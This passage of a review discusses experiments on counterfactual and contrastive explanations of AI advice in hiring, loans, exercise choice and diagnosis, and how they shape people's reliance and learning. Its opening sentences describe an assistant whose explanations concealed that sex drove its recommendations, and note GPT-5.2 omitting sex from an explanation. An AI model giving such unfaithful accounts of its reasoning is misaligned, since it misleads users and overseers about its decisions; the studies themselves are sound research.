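To explain its recommendation, the program picked any score on which the rejected candidate was lower. Raising that score would not have changed the recommendation, so the explanation was invalid. It also hid the only factor that affected the recommendation, much as GPT-5.2's explanation of its driving dilemma left out sex.

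Participants followed the assistant about 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified. Counterfactuals didn't significantly change how often they followed it or how much they said they trusted it. Only eight of the 294 people mentioned any systematic bias. More may have noticed it, because Kuhl and Bush asked only whether they had noticed anything about the tool, and answering was optional. Still, 51 people tried to work out the assistant's rule, suggesting, for example, that it favored education or the candidate on the left. Kuhl and Bush didn't ask participants whether they believed the explanations, but explanations that mentioned education could well have led some of them to suspect the wrong rule.

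Participants made the last 20 choices without the assistant. People who had received recommendations without explanations shifted towards the sex that the assistant had favoured. People who had also read counterfactuals shifted the other way, so those whose assistant had favoured women became more likely to choose men. This reversal surprised Kuhl and Bush, who had predicted that people would adopt the assistant's bias.

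They suggest that the explanations made people dimly aware of the bias, so that they resisted it and overcompensated. Alternatively, because every explanation described how the rejected candidate could have succeeded, a participant who read 14 of them about women, say, may have started to look at female candidates more favourably. The experiment can't distinguish between these accounts. In either case, resisting biased advice did not make people fair, since someone who now leans against the favoured sex is still judging candidates by sex.

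The reversal also rests on much less data than the number of participants suggests. Kuhl and Bush measured it only on pairs of candidates with equal total scores, because overall qualifications can't explain a preference between them. Only 130 people saw such pairs both before and after the advice. Given how widely the scores varied, roughly one pair in twelve should be tied, so each person's shift probably depends on one or two choices in each phase. The crossover between the groups was statistically significant (p = .003), but Kuhl and Bush don't report whether the shift in any single group differed from zero. Another experiment with many more tied pairs would show whether the reversal is real.

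### Persuading people to switch

A counterfactual might also persuade people to give up a choice they had already made. Byrne's 2026 review describes a series of experiments on this by Dai, Keane and colleagues, including Byrne, and lists the original paper as in submission. The review gives rough proportions but no sample sizes or statistical tests. Byrne (2024) already announced a finding about safe and risky choices in *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, so at least some of the data are probably more than two years old.

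The experiments used a problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and there are two programs for fighting it. Program A will save 200 people, while Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose A. When the same options are described by how many people will die, most choose B. People's preferences within each version are very strong, which makes this a hard test of persuasion.

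After participants had made the usual choice, they learned that an AI system proposed the opposite one. Only about one-fifth to one-quarter of them switched, compared with about half when the proposal came from a human expert. When the AI system added that the participant's choice would have led to a worse outcome in previous cases, between about one-third and nearly one-half switched. Counterfactuals about how things could have turned out better were also persuasive. The matched causal explanation, that previous outcomes were good because people had chosen the AI's option, had no such effect.

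Byrne thinks counterfactuals work here because people haven't fully considered their options. Someone who reads that program A will save 200 people may not think about the other 400, who will die. A sentence about what would have happened otherwise may prompt her to think about them.

These switches shouldn't count as errors. Program A saves 200 people for certain, and program B saves one-third of 600 on average, which is also 200, so neither choice is better by that measure. There is also little reason to protect the original preference, since most people reverse it when the experimenter describes the outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved.

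The counterfactual could have been a good reason to switch. If programme A would have done worse in previous cases, this breaks the tie in favour of B. But a participant who accepts the stated odds should not care how earlier gambles turned out, since they don't change the odds of the next one, just as three heads in a row don't make a fourth more likely. She might also wonder how the system could know what would have happened under a programme that nobody chose. The right response depends on which of these claims she should believe, and the problem doesn't give enough information to decide.

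The causal explanation may also have been less persuasive simply because it contained less relevant information. "The outcome was good because program B was chosen" gives no information about how program A would have done, while the counterfactual directly compares the AI's choice with the participant's own, which is the foil she cares about. People may have been responding to that extra information instead of to the word "if".

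These counterfactuals also differ from those in a loan letter because they describe what would have happened if people had chosen another programme, rather than what would have made the system recommend something else. A tool such as DiCE can't produce them just by changing inputs and rerunning the model, because they are claims about the effects of actions. The experiments show that such claims can be persuasive, but the kind of claim in the bank's letter to our applicant may not have the same effect.

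To detect undue persuasion, researchers need tasks where the AI's advice is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so they can test whether an explanation increases overreliance. The disease problem is unsuitable because it has no wrong answer.

### Are counterfactuals especially misleading?

A defender of counterfactuals can reply that people may misread any explanation, and that warnings help. Some evidence supports the first claim. In an exploratory analysis of 283 people, Spillner and colleagues found that non-counterfactual explanations of which features influenced the AI's answer also made people more likely to switch to that answer, at least when presented as text or a bar chart. So counterfactuals are not the only explanations that can persuade people, even if Byrne's matched causal explanation did not.

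The first claim is harder to assess for false beliefs about causes, because Tešić and Hahn compared counterfactuals only with no explanation. But counterfactuals could be riskier because they can sound like suggestions. "If Tom had owned an office plant" describes something Tom could do. A score of 0.2 for plants doesn't sound like a suggestion, although a reader could draw the same false conclusion from it.

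The second claim is true within limits. A warning about correlation can help people who misread a true explanation. It wouldn't have helped Kuhl and Bush's participants, whose explanations were false, and it doesn't tell Tom what to do instead of buying a plant. Causal recourse could tell him, but only if somebody knows what causes higher salaries.

A designer can also set a program such as DiCE to leave out features that nobody should act on. This would stop people from recommending penthouses, but it would also hide that the system uses penthouses to estimate salaries. Someone contesting the prediction may need to know that, but someone looking for advice is better off without it, so the same explanation probably can't serve both well.

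### Experts, repeated use and real stakes

All of these studies tested laypeople on short, imaginary tasks. Tešić and Hahn's participants rated their familiarity with AI at less than 3 out of 7. An expert on pay would be unlikely to think that plants raise salaries, but professionals often use prediction systems for questions they cannot answer from their own knowledge, and on those questions they may be as easy to mislead as anyone.

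Training doesn't seem to make people immune to explanations in general. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students incentives to diagnose correctly. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The experiment tested whether people follow advice, so it doesn't show whether they would also mistake a correlation for a cause.

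Repeated use could make false beliefs stronger or weaker. Tešić and Hahn's participants saw one explanation for each feature in a session of about eight minutes. Someone who reads every week that plants are associated with higher predicted salaries may come to take the connection for granted, or she may see several colleagues buy plants and get no raise. Kuhl and Bush's participants received 20 recommendations and made their final choices in the same session, so nobody knows whether either shift in their preferences would have lasted until the next day.

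The lack of stakes probably matters most in the Tom experiment. Participants moved a slider on behalf of an imaginary friend, and for the more demanding suggestions the question told them to ignore the cost. Someone who barely believed that office plants make a difference could still move the slider a few points to the right. A real user would probably look for other evidence that a degree would raise her salary before paying for one. Researchers could test this by letting participants spend part of their own payment on changing a feature, in a task where only some of the features the system uses affect the outcome.

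## Experiments on joint decisions, reliance and skill

A doctor who expected pneumonia may have to decide whether to accept an AI's diagnosis of heart failure. To test this kind of judgement, researchers give people cases with known answers and divide them into three groups. One group decides alone, another also sees the AI's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. Any difference between the first two groups comes from the advice, and any difference between the last two comes from the explanation. Without the advice-only group, researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

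Some of the AI's advice in these experiments has to be wrong, and the proportion of wrong advice can determine the result. The table shows a hypothetical experiment in which each case has two possible answers and the explanation makes people more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People follow the advice when it is right | 70% | 90% |
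| People follow the advice when it is wrong | 50% | 80% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases | 66 | 76 |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right in 50 of 100 cases | 60 | 55 |

The explanation appears to succeed in the third row and fail in the fourth, although people respond to advice in the same way in both. Researchers usually decide how often the AI errs, so they partly determine the result. In the three experiments described in detail below, the AI was right in 62.5%, 50% and 71% of cases. Overall accuracy therefore means little without separate figures for right and wrong advice.

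Researchers also decide whether participants answer before seeing the AI's advice. If participants see the advice first, someone who agrees with it may have reached the same answer alone, so counting agreement can overstate reliance. If they answer first and can then revise, researchers can see who changed their answer after the advice. But committing to an answer can also make people think harder, so this design may not show how they would use a tool that gives its advice immediately.

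### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that reported how well people and AI performed alone and together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems they tested are now old. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, this shortfall was 0.27 standard deviations.

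The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations, but when people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research group's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. At identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

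Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, people who are worse at the task than the AI need explanations most but are least able to tell whether those explanations make sense.

Explanations made no significant difference in this analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give them less attention. That advice seems too sweeping for counterfactual and contrastive explanations. They recorded only whether an experiment included an explanation, so a heatmap counted the same as a carefully chosen comparison. They also compared experiments that differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and the results varied enormously. They expect explanations to work better with some types of AI than with others, but had too few studies to test this. Comparing kinds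 of explanation within one experiment avoids most of these problems.

### Counterfactuals for the lender

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, made such a comparison with loan applications. Their 288 participants played the lender, not the applicant who receives the bank's letter. They practised on eight applications with feedback, then judged eight more without it and earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

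One group saw only the application. Another also saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction, and its accuracy of 83% on earlier test data. The other four groups saw all this and one kind of explanation, but only one of the four kinds was counterfactual. It came from DiCE and showed three altered versions of the application that would have changed the AI's prediction. The other groups saw the three most similar past applications, SHAP scores for how much each detail counted towards the prediction, or a rule that the application met. (SHAP is a widely used feature attribution method.)

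The evidence that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Compared with no AI, the estimated improvement would raise someone from 50% correct to about 60%. Its p-value was .0149, above the .01 threshold that Cau and Spano had set in advance because they were testing several hypotheses. They found no significant differences in accuracy when they compared the six groups in pairs. With only 48 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between two kinds of explanation.

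In an exploratory analysis, Cau and Spano estimated that counterfactuals had an effect of 0.87 on accuracy, with a further −0.84 when the AI's prediction was correct. (Both figures are log-odds, where zero means no effect.) They conclude that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but sometimes confuse people when the AI is already right. But in the usual coding of such models, 0.87 is the effect when the AI is wrong, and the effect when it is right is the sum of the two figures, only 0.03. On this reading, counterfactuals supported appropriate reliance, because they helped people reject bad advice and hardly changed how they responded to good advice.

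An effect of 0.87 would raise a score of 15% to about 30%. Participants who saw the AI's advice were right in only 15% to 28% of the cases where it was wrong, so there was plenty of room for improvement. A counterfactual might help because it shows how close a decision was. If a slightly higher income would have turned a refusal into an approval, the lender has a reason to take another look. However, only three of the eight cases had wrong advice, and this comparison was one of many that Cau and Spano made after testing their main hypotheses. Researchers would have to predict the effect in advance and test it on many more cases in another experiment.

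Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP scores. In the SafeLimit experiment, by contrast, people were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations. The format may explain the difference, because SafeLimit's users read one short sentence, while these lenders had to compare an application with three altered copies, each with eleven details. The similar past applications, shown in almost the same layout, had no measurable effect on decisions, so if the counterfactuals did help, the layout is unlikely to be the reason.

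The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. High confidence more than tripled the odds that participants agreed with the AI. In one case the AI wrongly recommended approval with high confidence, and 85% of participants who saw the advice approved the loan.

### Giving up a right answer for a wrong one

A lender who agrees with bad advice may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) instead counted how often 200 participants changed their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. The participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. A harmful change replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and a helpful change did the reverse.

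About half of the participants also saw a SHAP explanation, which listed how features of the car had affected the estimate. The experiment therefore tested feature attribution and provides no direct evidence about counterfactuals. The AI was originally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that half of its recommendations in the experiment were wrong. Participants received no feedback, so they couldn't discover that the recommendations were no better than chance.

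On average, each participant made 1.0 harmful changes and 0.6 helpful ones, so the advice left people slightly worse off. Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations contribute to such harm by making the system seem transparent. In their statistical model, people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with more harmful changes. Transparency also had a direct effect in the other direction. The model adds these up as follows, in standardised units:

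| Path from perceived transparency to harmful changes | Effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

The direct effect suggests that transparency can help people catch the AI's mistakes. But the other two effects together outweigh it, so people who found the system more transparent made more harmful changes overall. They also made more helpful changes, by almost the same amount (0.174), although none of the separate paths to helpful changes was significant.

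The table describes participants' impressions of the AI, but the researchers randomly assigned only the explanation. The explanation's correlation with harmful changes was 0.105. In a sample of 200, a correlation at least that large would occur about one time in seven if the explanation had no effect. Participants reported their impressions after finishing the task, so those who had often followed the AI may have convinced themselves afterwards that it seemed competent. The experiment is reasonable evidence that trust and harmful changes were correlated, but weak evidence that explanations cause either.

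### Predicting what the person would have chosen

The explanations in these two experiments took no account of what the participant believed. Buçinca and colleagues think this is partly why people learn so little from AI advice. They cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which recommendations with explanations didn't improve participants' own decisions, even though participants could have learned from the facts in the explanations.

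Buçinca and colleagues propose a contrastive explanation that compares the AI's choice with a predicted human foil, the answer a person would probably have given. They tested it by asking people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor and group activities. The AI chooses pilates. A second model, trained on the choices of ordinary people, predicts that they would pick resistance training.

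A program then compares the two exercises on intensity, on the character's goals and on her preferences. For each of these, it calculates

weight × match of the AI's choice − weight × match of the foil

The match measures how well the exercise suits Natalie in that respect, and the weight measures how much that respect matters. The researchers estimated the weights from the judgements of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement. The figures in the table are invented, but they produce the explanation participants saw.

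| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Building muscle | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Flexibility | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Indoor and group activity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

As with heart failure and pneumonia, the explanation leaves out factors that count equally for both options. Flexibility has a positive difference, so it becomes the reason for choosing pilates. Building muscle has a negative difference, so it is presented as an advantage of resistance training. GPT-4, a language model, then writes the text and adds basic facts, such as how pilates makes people more flexible. The unilateral explanation for Natalie also mentioned that pilates suits her fitness level and is an indoor group activity. Both points are reasonable, but they don't address why someone might have preferred resistance training.

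The researchers trained a simple model of ordinary people on 100 choices by 20 people. It correctly predicted which of two exercises someone would prefer 69% of the time. People chose the best exercise only 30% of the time, but in a check on 50 new characters, the model's top choice matched the expert's in 60% of cases. The foil had to differ from the expert's choice, so when the two matched, the program used the model's second choice. Participants still read that "many people" would choose it, which was probably an exaggeration.

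Even so, for about 37% of characters, the predicted foil differed from the one given by the usual method, which takes the AI's own second choice.

### Later decisions without the AI

The researchers recruited 800 people online and kept 628 for the analysis. Each participant first worked alone, choosing exercises for five characters, then chose for 14 characters under one of five conditions, and finally chose for five more alone. Performance on the last five, adjusted for performance on the first five, measured what people had learned. In the middle stage, the AI was right for ten characters and wrong for four.

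One condition had no AI, and another gave participants the AI's choice with a unilateral explanation. The other three gave contrastive explanations with different foils: the predicted human choice, a random exercise, or the participant's own answer, given before she saw the advice. In this last condition, participants whose answer matched the AI's read a unilateral explanation instead.

| Condition | Later accuracy without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
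|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, own answer as foil | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Unilateral | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| No AI | 0.32 | – |

People who had read explanations with a predicted foil did significantly better afterwards than people who had read unilateral ones (p = .02). The gain was modest, equivalent to 0.4 more correct answers out of five. Unilateral explanations did not lead to significantly better results than no AI.

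This learning didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of decisions made with the AI. Assisted accuracy was 0.56 with a predicted foil, 0.57 with the participant's own answer as the foil and 0.58 with unilateral explanations, with no significant differences. Measuring only assisted accuracy would have missed the effect of explanation type on learning.

None of the contrastive explanations significantly reduced overreliance. For the four characters on whom the AI was wrong, people with AI were right 14% of the time and people without it 29%. Buçinca and colleagues found no sign that seeing two options made people more critical of the advice, although a second opinion had done so in earlier research.

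How competent people felt didn't correlate with how much their decisions improved. People who read contrastive explanations with a predicted or random foil felt as free in their choices as people without AI, and freer than people who read unilateral explanations. Those who had to answer first felt less competent and less connected to the AI than the other groups with AI. Buçinca and colleagues compare the experience to having a micromanager.

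### What produced the improvement

In theory, these explanations work by addressing what the particular person has misunderstood. The results only partly support this, since the predicted foil did better than a random one but the difference was only marginally significant (p = .09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise suits most characters in some way, so comparing it with the AI's choice can still be instructive. They expect a random foil to be much less useful in medicine, where most treatments would be obviously wrong for a given patient.

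It is harder to explain why the participant's own answer didn't make the best foil. It shows exactly what she believed, yet using it was not significantly better than giving a unilateral explanation. It was not significantly worse than using the predicted foil either, so the order of the scores may be due to chance. If the predicted foil really is better, people may learn less from having their own choices criticised than from reading about other people's mistakes. There is some evidence that they did learn from the criticism, since their first answers improved over the 14 tasks, while the answers of people without AI did not.

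The comparison with no AI is less reliable than the comparison between explanations. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but only from the groups with AI. This could make AI assistance look better than it was, because similar people stayed in the group without AI. The exclusions matter less for the difference between predicted foils and unilateral explanations, since the same rule applied to both groups.

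The result on overreliance has a more serious limitation. When the simulated AI made a mistake, it recommended the exercise that the human model ranked first, and the predicted foil was the next most likely wrong answer. Neither option on the screen was correct, so participants had to reject both and think of a third. People would also often make the same mistakes by themselves, so some of the 58% who followed wrong advice may have chosen the same exercise without it.

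The doctor's case is different, because pneumonia may be the right diagnosis when the system returns heart failure. A contrastive explanation might then help by reminding her of the reasons for pneumonia, or it might lead her to abandon a correct diagnosis. The researchers didn't test this with the predicted foil, which was always wrong. They did find that people who rejected the AI's choice picked the foil more often if they had seen it, and the effect was about the same whether the foil was predicted or random. Mentioning an alternative seems to make people more likely to choose it, which is useful only when the alternative is good.

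The group that answered first provides a little evidence on this point. Some of its members must have been right when the AI was wrong, and then read an argument against their correct answer. Deciding first had reduced overreliance in earlier experiments, but this group followed wrong advice as often as everyone else. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed at the person's own answer is more persuasive, and that this cancelled the benefit of deciding first.

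The experiment also did not measure lasting skill, because participants made their last five choices in the same session. They may have learned something narrower than how to match exercises to people. The same seven exercises appeared every time, and the human model chose boxing and aerobics less often than the expert did, so a participant could have improved somewhat just by noticing that people underrate these two.

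The task also suited learning, because the explanations contained facts about exercises that apply to many people. Buçinca and colleagues expect less improvement in tasks such as hiring, where there are fewer such facts to learn. They also warn that an explanation that teaches effectively could spread misinformation if it is wrong, and they recommend showing explanations only when the system is confident. But this protects users only if the system is usually right when it is confident, and participants in the loan experiment readily followed a confident AI when it was wrong.

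### Who learned from the comparison

Participants also completed a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to look for evidence against one's own views and take other opinions seriously. With a predicted foil, later accuracy was 0.52 for high scorers and 0.42 for low scorers (p = .01). With a random foil, the figures were 0.46 and 0.38 (p = .05). The gap was only 0.02 for unilateral explanations and 0.01 when the participant's own answer was the foil.

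This makes sense if people have to consider the foil seriously to learn anything from it. But Buçinca and colleagues tested the gap separately in each condition, and finding a significant gap in one condition but not another doesn't prove that the gaps differ. Open-minded people may also differ from others in education or patience, which could explain part of the result. Less open-minded people gained less from the comparisons, but there is no sign that the comparisons harmed them. They scored 0.42 with a predicted foil and 0.38 with a unilateral explanation.

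Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much people enjoy thinking hard. Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Cau and Spano found that this trait made a significant difference to how well people did with explanations.

### Evidence without a recommendation

All the explanations so far in this section accompany the AI's answer, and most of them support it. In his 2023 paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller proposed a different approach, which he calls evaluative AI. The system gives no recommendation and instead shows evidence for and against whatever hypothesis the user is considering.

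The doctor could begin with pneumonia. The system might show that the patient's fever and breathlessness support it, but that it doesn't easily explain the swollen ankles. She could then ask about heart failure and see that the ankles fit but the fever doesn't. This uses much the same information as the contrastive explanation of the case, but she chooses which diagnoses to compare, so the system doesn't need to predict her foil. It also doesn't recommend a diagnosis.

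In 2024, Miller and colleagues turned the proposal into an interactive tool in which users revise their hypotheses and see how the evidence changes. According to Buçinca and colleagues, users seem to avoid the bad experience of having an AI criticise an answer they have already given. This removes one practical objection, that people might refuse to use such a tool.

Related experiments give some reason to expect better decisions too. Buçinca and colleagues cite work on fact-checking with language models, in which people who saw reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false were less likely to follow the model when it was wrong. In their own experiment, people read one sentence acknowledging the foil's advantages, followed by an argument for the AI's choice, and overreliance stayed the same. The tasks were so different that the comparison is only suggestive, but giving reasons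 for both sides may matter more than mentioning two options.

Leaving out the recommendation may also help people learn, though perhaps not everyone equally. Cau and Spano describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina that gave people explanations about nutrition without a recommendation. Those who enjoy effortful thinking learned more than those who don't.

The approach has a drawback when the AI is much better than the person. The people who judged hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's predictions. If they had seen only the evidence, they might have spotted more of the AI's mistakes, but they could also have weighed the evidence badly and lost much of that 14-point gain. Evaluative AI looks more promising for people who are already good at the task, like those who identified birds, because they can judge the evidence better.

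It also depends on the user to think of the right hypothesis. A doctor who considers only pneumonia and heart failure won't see the evidence for a clot in the lung, though a recommendation might have suggested that diagnosis. The system could list several diagnoses, but if it put the likeliest first, she might treat the order as a recommendation. Examining each one also takes time, and Buçinca and colleagues note that methods that make people think harder about AI advice often slow them down.

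Deciding for herself also doesn't protect the doctor from the system's errors. If its data led it to underestimate how often patients with pneumonia also have swollen ankles, it will present swollen ankles as strong evidence against pneumonia. She may then reject the correct diagnosis and believe that she decided independently.

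## Studies of expertise and personal background

People with different expertise can draw different conclusions from the same explanation. Suppose a system diagnoses heart failure and explains that it would have diagnosed pneumonia if the patient's ankles had not been swollen. A doctor who knows that some blood pressure drugs make ankles swell will check whether the patient takes one, and if he does, she has a reason to doubt the diagnosis. A student who has never heard of this side effect may find the explanation convincing.

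A doctor who reads a counterfactual explanation of an AI's decision about a patient's ankle draws on her medical knowledge. A programmer may know nothing about ankles, but she knows enough about AI to understand that the explanation describes the system, not the patient, and that another change might also have flipped the result. Habits of thought also matter. Of two doctors with the same training, one may read an explanation to find out whether she is wrong, while the other only glances at it to see whether it agrees with her.

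Studies that compare experts with lay people tend to confound all three factors, because the groups may differ in each of them. One way to isolate subject knowledge is to recruit similar people and vary the subject matter.

### One app with two sets of labels

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, ran four experiments with 177, 173, 184 and 186 people. About half of the participants used SafeLimit, the imaginary drink-driving app from Warren and colleagues' experiment. The others used ChemSafe, an app for checking whether chemicals were safe to handle. ChemSafe had the same numbers and rule as SafeLimit but different labels. Units of alcohol became pH, body weight became an "occupational exposure limit", and a full or empty stomach became one of two "PNEC ratings".

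Participants first saw 16 cases with the app's answers. Some read counterfactual explanations and others read causal ones, and everyone rated how helpful each explanation was. They then saw 16 new cases without answers or explanations. In two experiments, they predicted the app's answers. In the other two, they imagined being in the situation and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical.

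For each task, one experiment used an app that was always right and the other used an app that was always wrong. The wrong app also gave wrong explanations, for example that somebody was under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach. The table shows how often participants' answers matched the app's, where guessing would give 50%.

| Task | The app's answers | Match on drink-driving | Match on chemicals |
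|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the app | Right | 66% | 56% |
| Predict the app | Wrong | 42% | 52% |
| Decide for oneself | Right | 63% | 57% |
| Decide for oneself | Wrong | 43% | 53% |

People predicted the correct app better when they knew the subject, but they don't seem to have learned more from the app. Their predictions about drink-driving matched the correct app 66% of the time. With the wrong app, the figure would have been 34% if they had relied only on what they already knew about alcohol, and 66% if they had relied only on what they learned from the app. It was 42%. Assuming that the two influences simply add up, prior knowledge added about 12 percentage points to agreement with the correct app on drink-driving and 2 on chemicals, while training with the app added about 4 on both. This is a rough estimate, because different people took part in each experiment and may learn differently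 from an app that makes obvious mistakes.

Four points is very little. All the cases were close to the legal limit, which made them hard, and the explanations were vague. For example, "She would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units" is true of almost anybody.

Knowledge of the subject mainly helped people judge the explanations. They rated the app's explanations as more helpful for drink-driving than for chemicals when the app was right, but rated the drink-driving explanations as much less helpful when it was wrong. Most people can tell that an empty stomach doesn't keep a drinker under the limit, but few know whether a PNEC rating of EC10 makes a chemical safe. An explanation can therefore help people notice a bad decision, but only if they know enough about the subject to see that the reason is absurd.

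Familiarity with the subject didn't change how counterfactual explanations compared with causal ones. When people predicted the decisions of an app that was correct, they rated counterfactuals as more helpful for both familiar and unfamiliar subjects, but their predictions were no more accurate with them. When the app was wrong, they no longer rated counterfactuals as more helpful.

Counterfactuals had an advantage in accuracy only when people made their own decisions and the app was right. People who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app slightly more often in those cases (p = .03). But they did about 15 points better than the causal group when it was safe to go ahead, and about 8 points worse when it wasn't. Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations help most when they mention the bad result, which counterfactuals do for safe cases and causal explanations do for unsafe ones. A simpler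 reading is that counterfactuals made people more willing to go ahead in general, since nobody saw explanations while deciding. That would be worrying for an app about drink-driving, even if it raised the average score.

### Therapists and lay people

Another approach is to give experts and lay people the same task. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) did this with seven therapists and ten lay people. Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They judged how fully each patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other movements, such as leaning the trunk.

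A neural network gave its own assessment with one of two kinds of explanation, and every participant used both kinds. The feature explanation was a chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides on the three most important measurements according to SHAP. The counterfactual explanation, generated with DiCE, described how those measurements would have to change for the network to give a different score. The screen that Lee and Chew illustrate has both the chart and the counterfactuals, so the study may have compared a chart alone with a chart plus counterfactuals.

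When the network was right, people made better assessments with either kind of explanation than they did alone. When it was wrong, they overrelied on it with both kinds, but 21% less with counterfactuals. The table shows how much wrong advice lowered each group's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both misses and false alarms.

| | Feature explanations | Counterfactual explanations |
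|---|---|---|
| Therapists | −8.6 | −2.8 |
| Lay people | −18.0 | −14.0 |

Expertise made more difference than the type of explanation. Counterfactuals reduced the loss by 5.8 points for therapists and 4.0 for lay people, but therapists lost 9 to 11 points less than lay people whichever explanation they had. This fits Celar and Byrne's results, since a therapist can see for herself that a patient is leaning backwards.

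Lee and Chew report that, when they counted decisions instead of using F1 scores, counterfactuals improved the handling of wrong advice by 19% among therapists and 35% among lay people, but therapists gained more in F1 score. The groups were too small for either difference to show who benefits more from counterfactuals. There were only seven therapists, so one unusually trusting or stubborn person could noticeably change their group's result.

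The network was also wrong far more often than a useful system would be. It had done well in earlier tests, but only three of its eight outputs in the experiment were right. Participants rated their trust in the system at 74 out of 100 with feature explanations and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower rating better calibrated because it is closer to 37.5%, the share of outputs that were right. But a trust rating isn't an estimate of accuracy, and anything that made people more suspicious would have moved the rating closer to 37.5%. A system that was usually right would provide a better test, because participants who distrusted it would then risk rejecting correct outputs.

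Explanations don't always help people with more expertise less; the benefit may depend on how much a person still has to learn about the task. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues with 223 doctors who read X-rays. Marks on the image that explained the advice significantly improved diagnoses by emergency and internal medicine doctors (p = .042), but not by radiologists (p = .12). The non-radiologists knew enough medicine to use the marks and had less practice at finding the same things unaided. These results don't prove that the groups differ, and the explanations weren't counterfactuals.

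### What clinicians like

In several studies, researchers asked clinicians for their opinions of explanations instead of testing their decisions. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres. They used a neural network that estimates the risk that a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They created synthetic cases by altering some of the values in the records of five high-risk patients, and an expert clinician checked the cases for realism.

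For each case, participants ranked the five features they thought best indicated the patient's high risk. They then saw three explanations in random order and could revise their ranking after each one. The feature attribution scored how much each measurement had raised the risk. The rule gave conditions sufficient to keep the patient in the top 5% for risk. The counterfactual replaced as few features as possible with other patients' values until the risk fell below that level.

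Participants also rated their agreement with statements about each explanation, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The table gives the average ratings, the number of ranking changes, and the comments participants wrote at the end.

| | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
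| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features ranked differently afterwards | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Positive comments | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| Negative comments | 5 | 15 | 12 |

Feature attribution ranked first on every measure, and its lead was statistically significant in the case-by-case results. But after adjustment for other factors, its ratings were only about a fifth of a point higher. When participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

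The comparison of ranking changes also favoured feature attribution. The attribution display showed the five highest-scoring features plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, so it had 5 to 7 features, while the other two explanations averaged about 4. Nurses who saw the attribution first had already seen every feature in the other explanations, while those who saw it last could still find new features in it. Showing the explanations in random order doesn't remove this advantage.

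Changing a ranking isn't necessarily an improvement either, because there was no correct ranking to compare it with. The model had classed all five patients as high-risk, and participants didn't have to decide what to do for them. Brown and colleagues recommend that hospitals prioritize feature attribution. Their results give reason to expect that clinicians will like it, but not that they will make better decisions with it.

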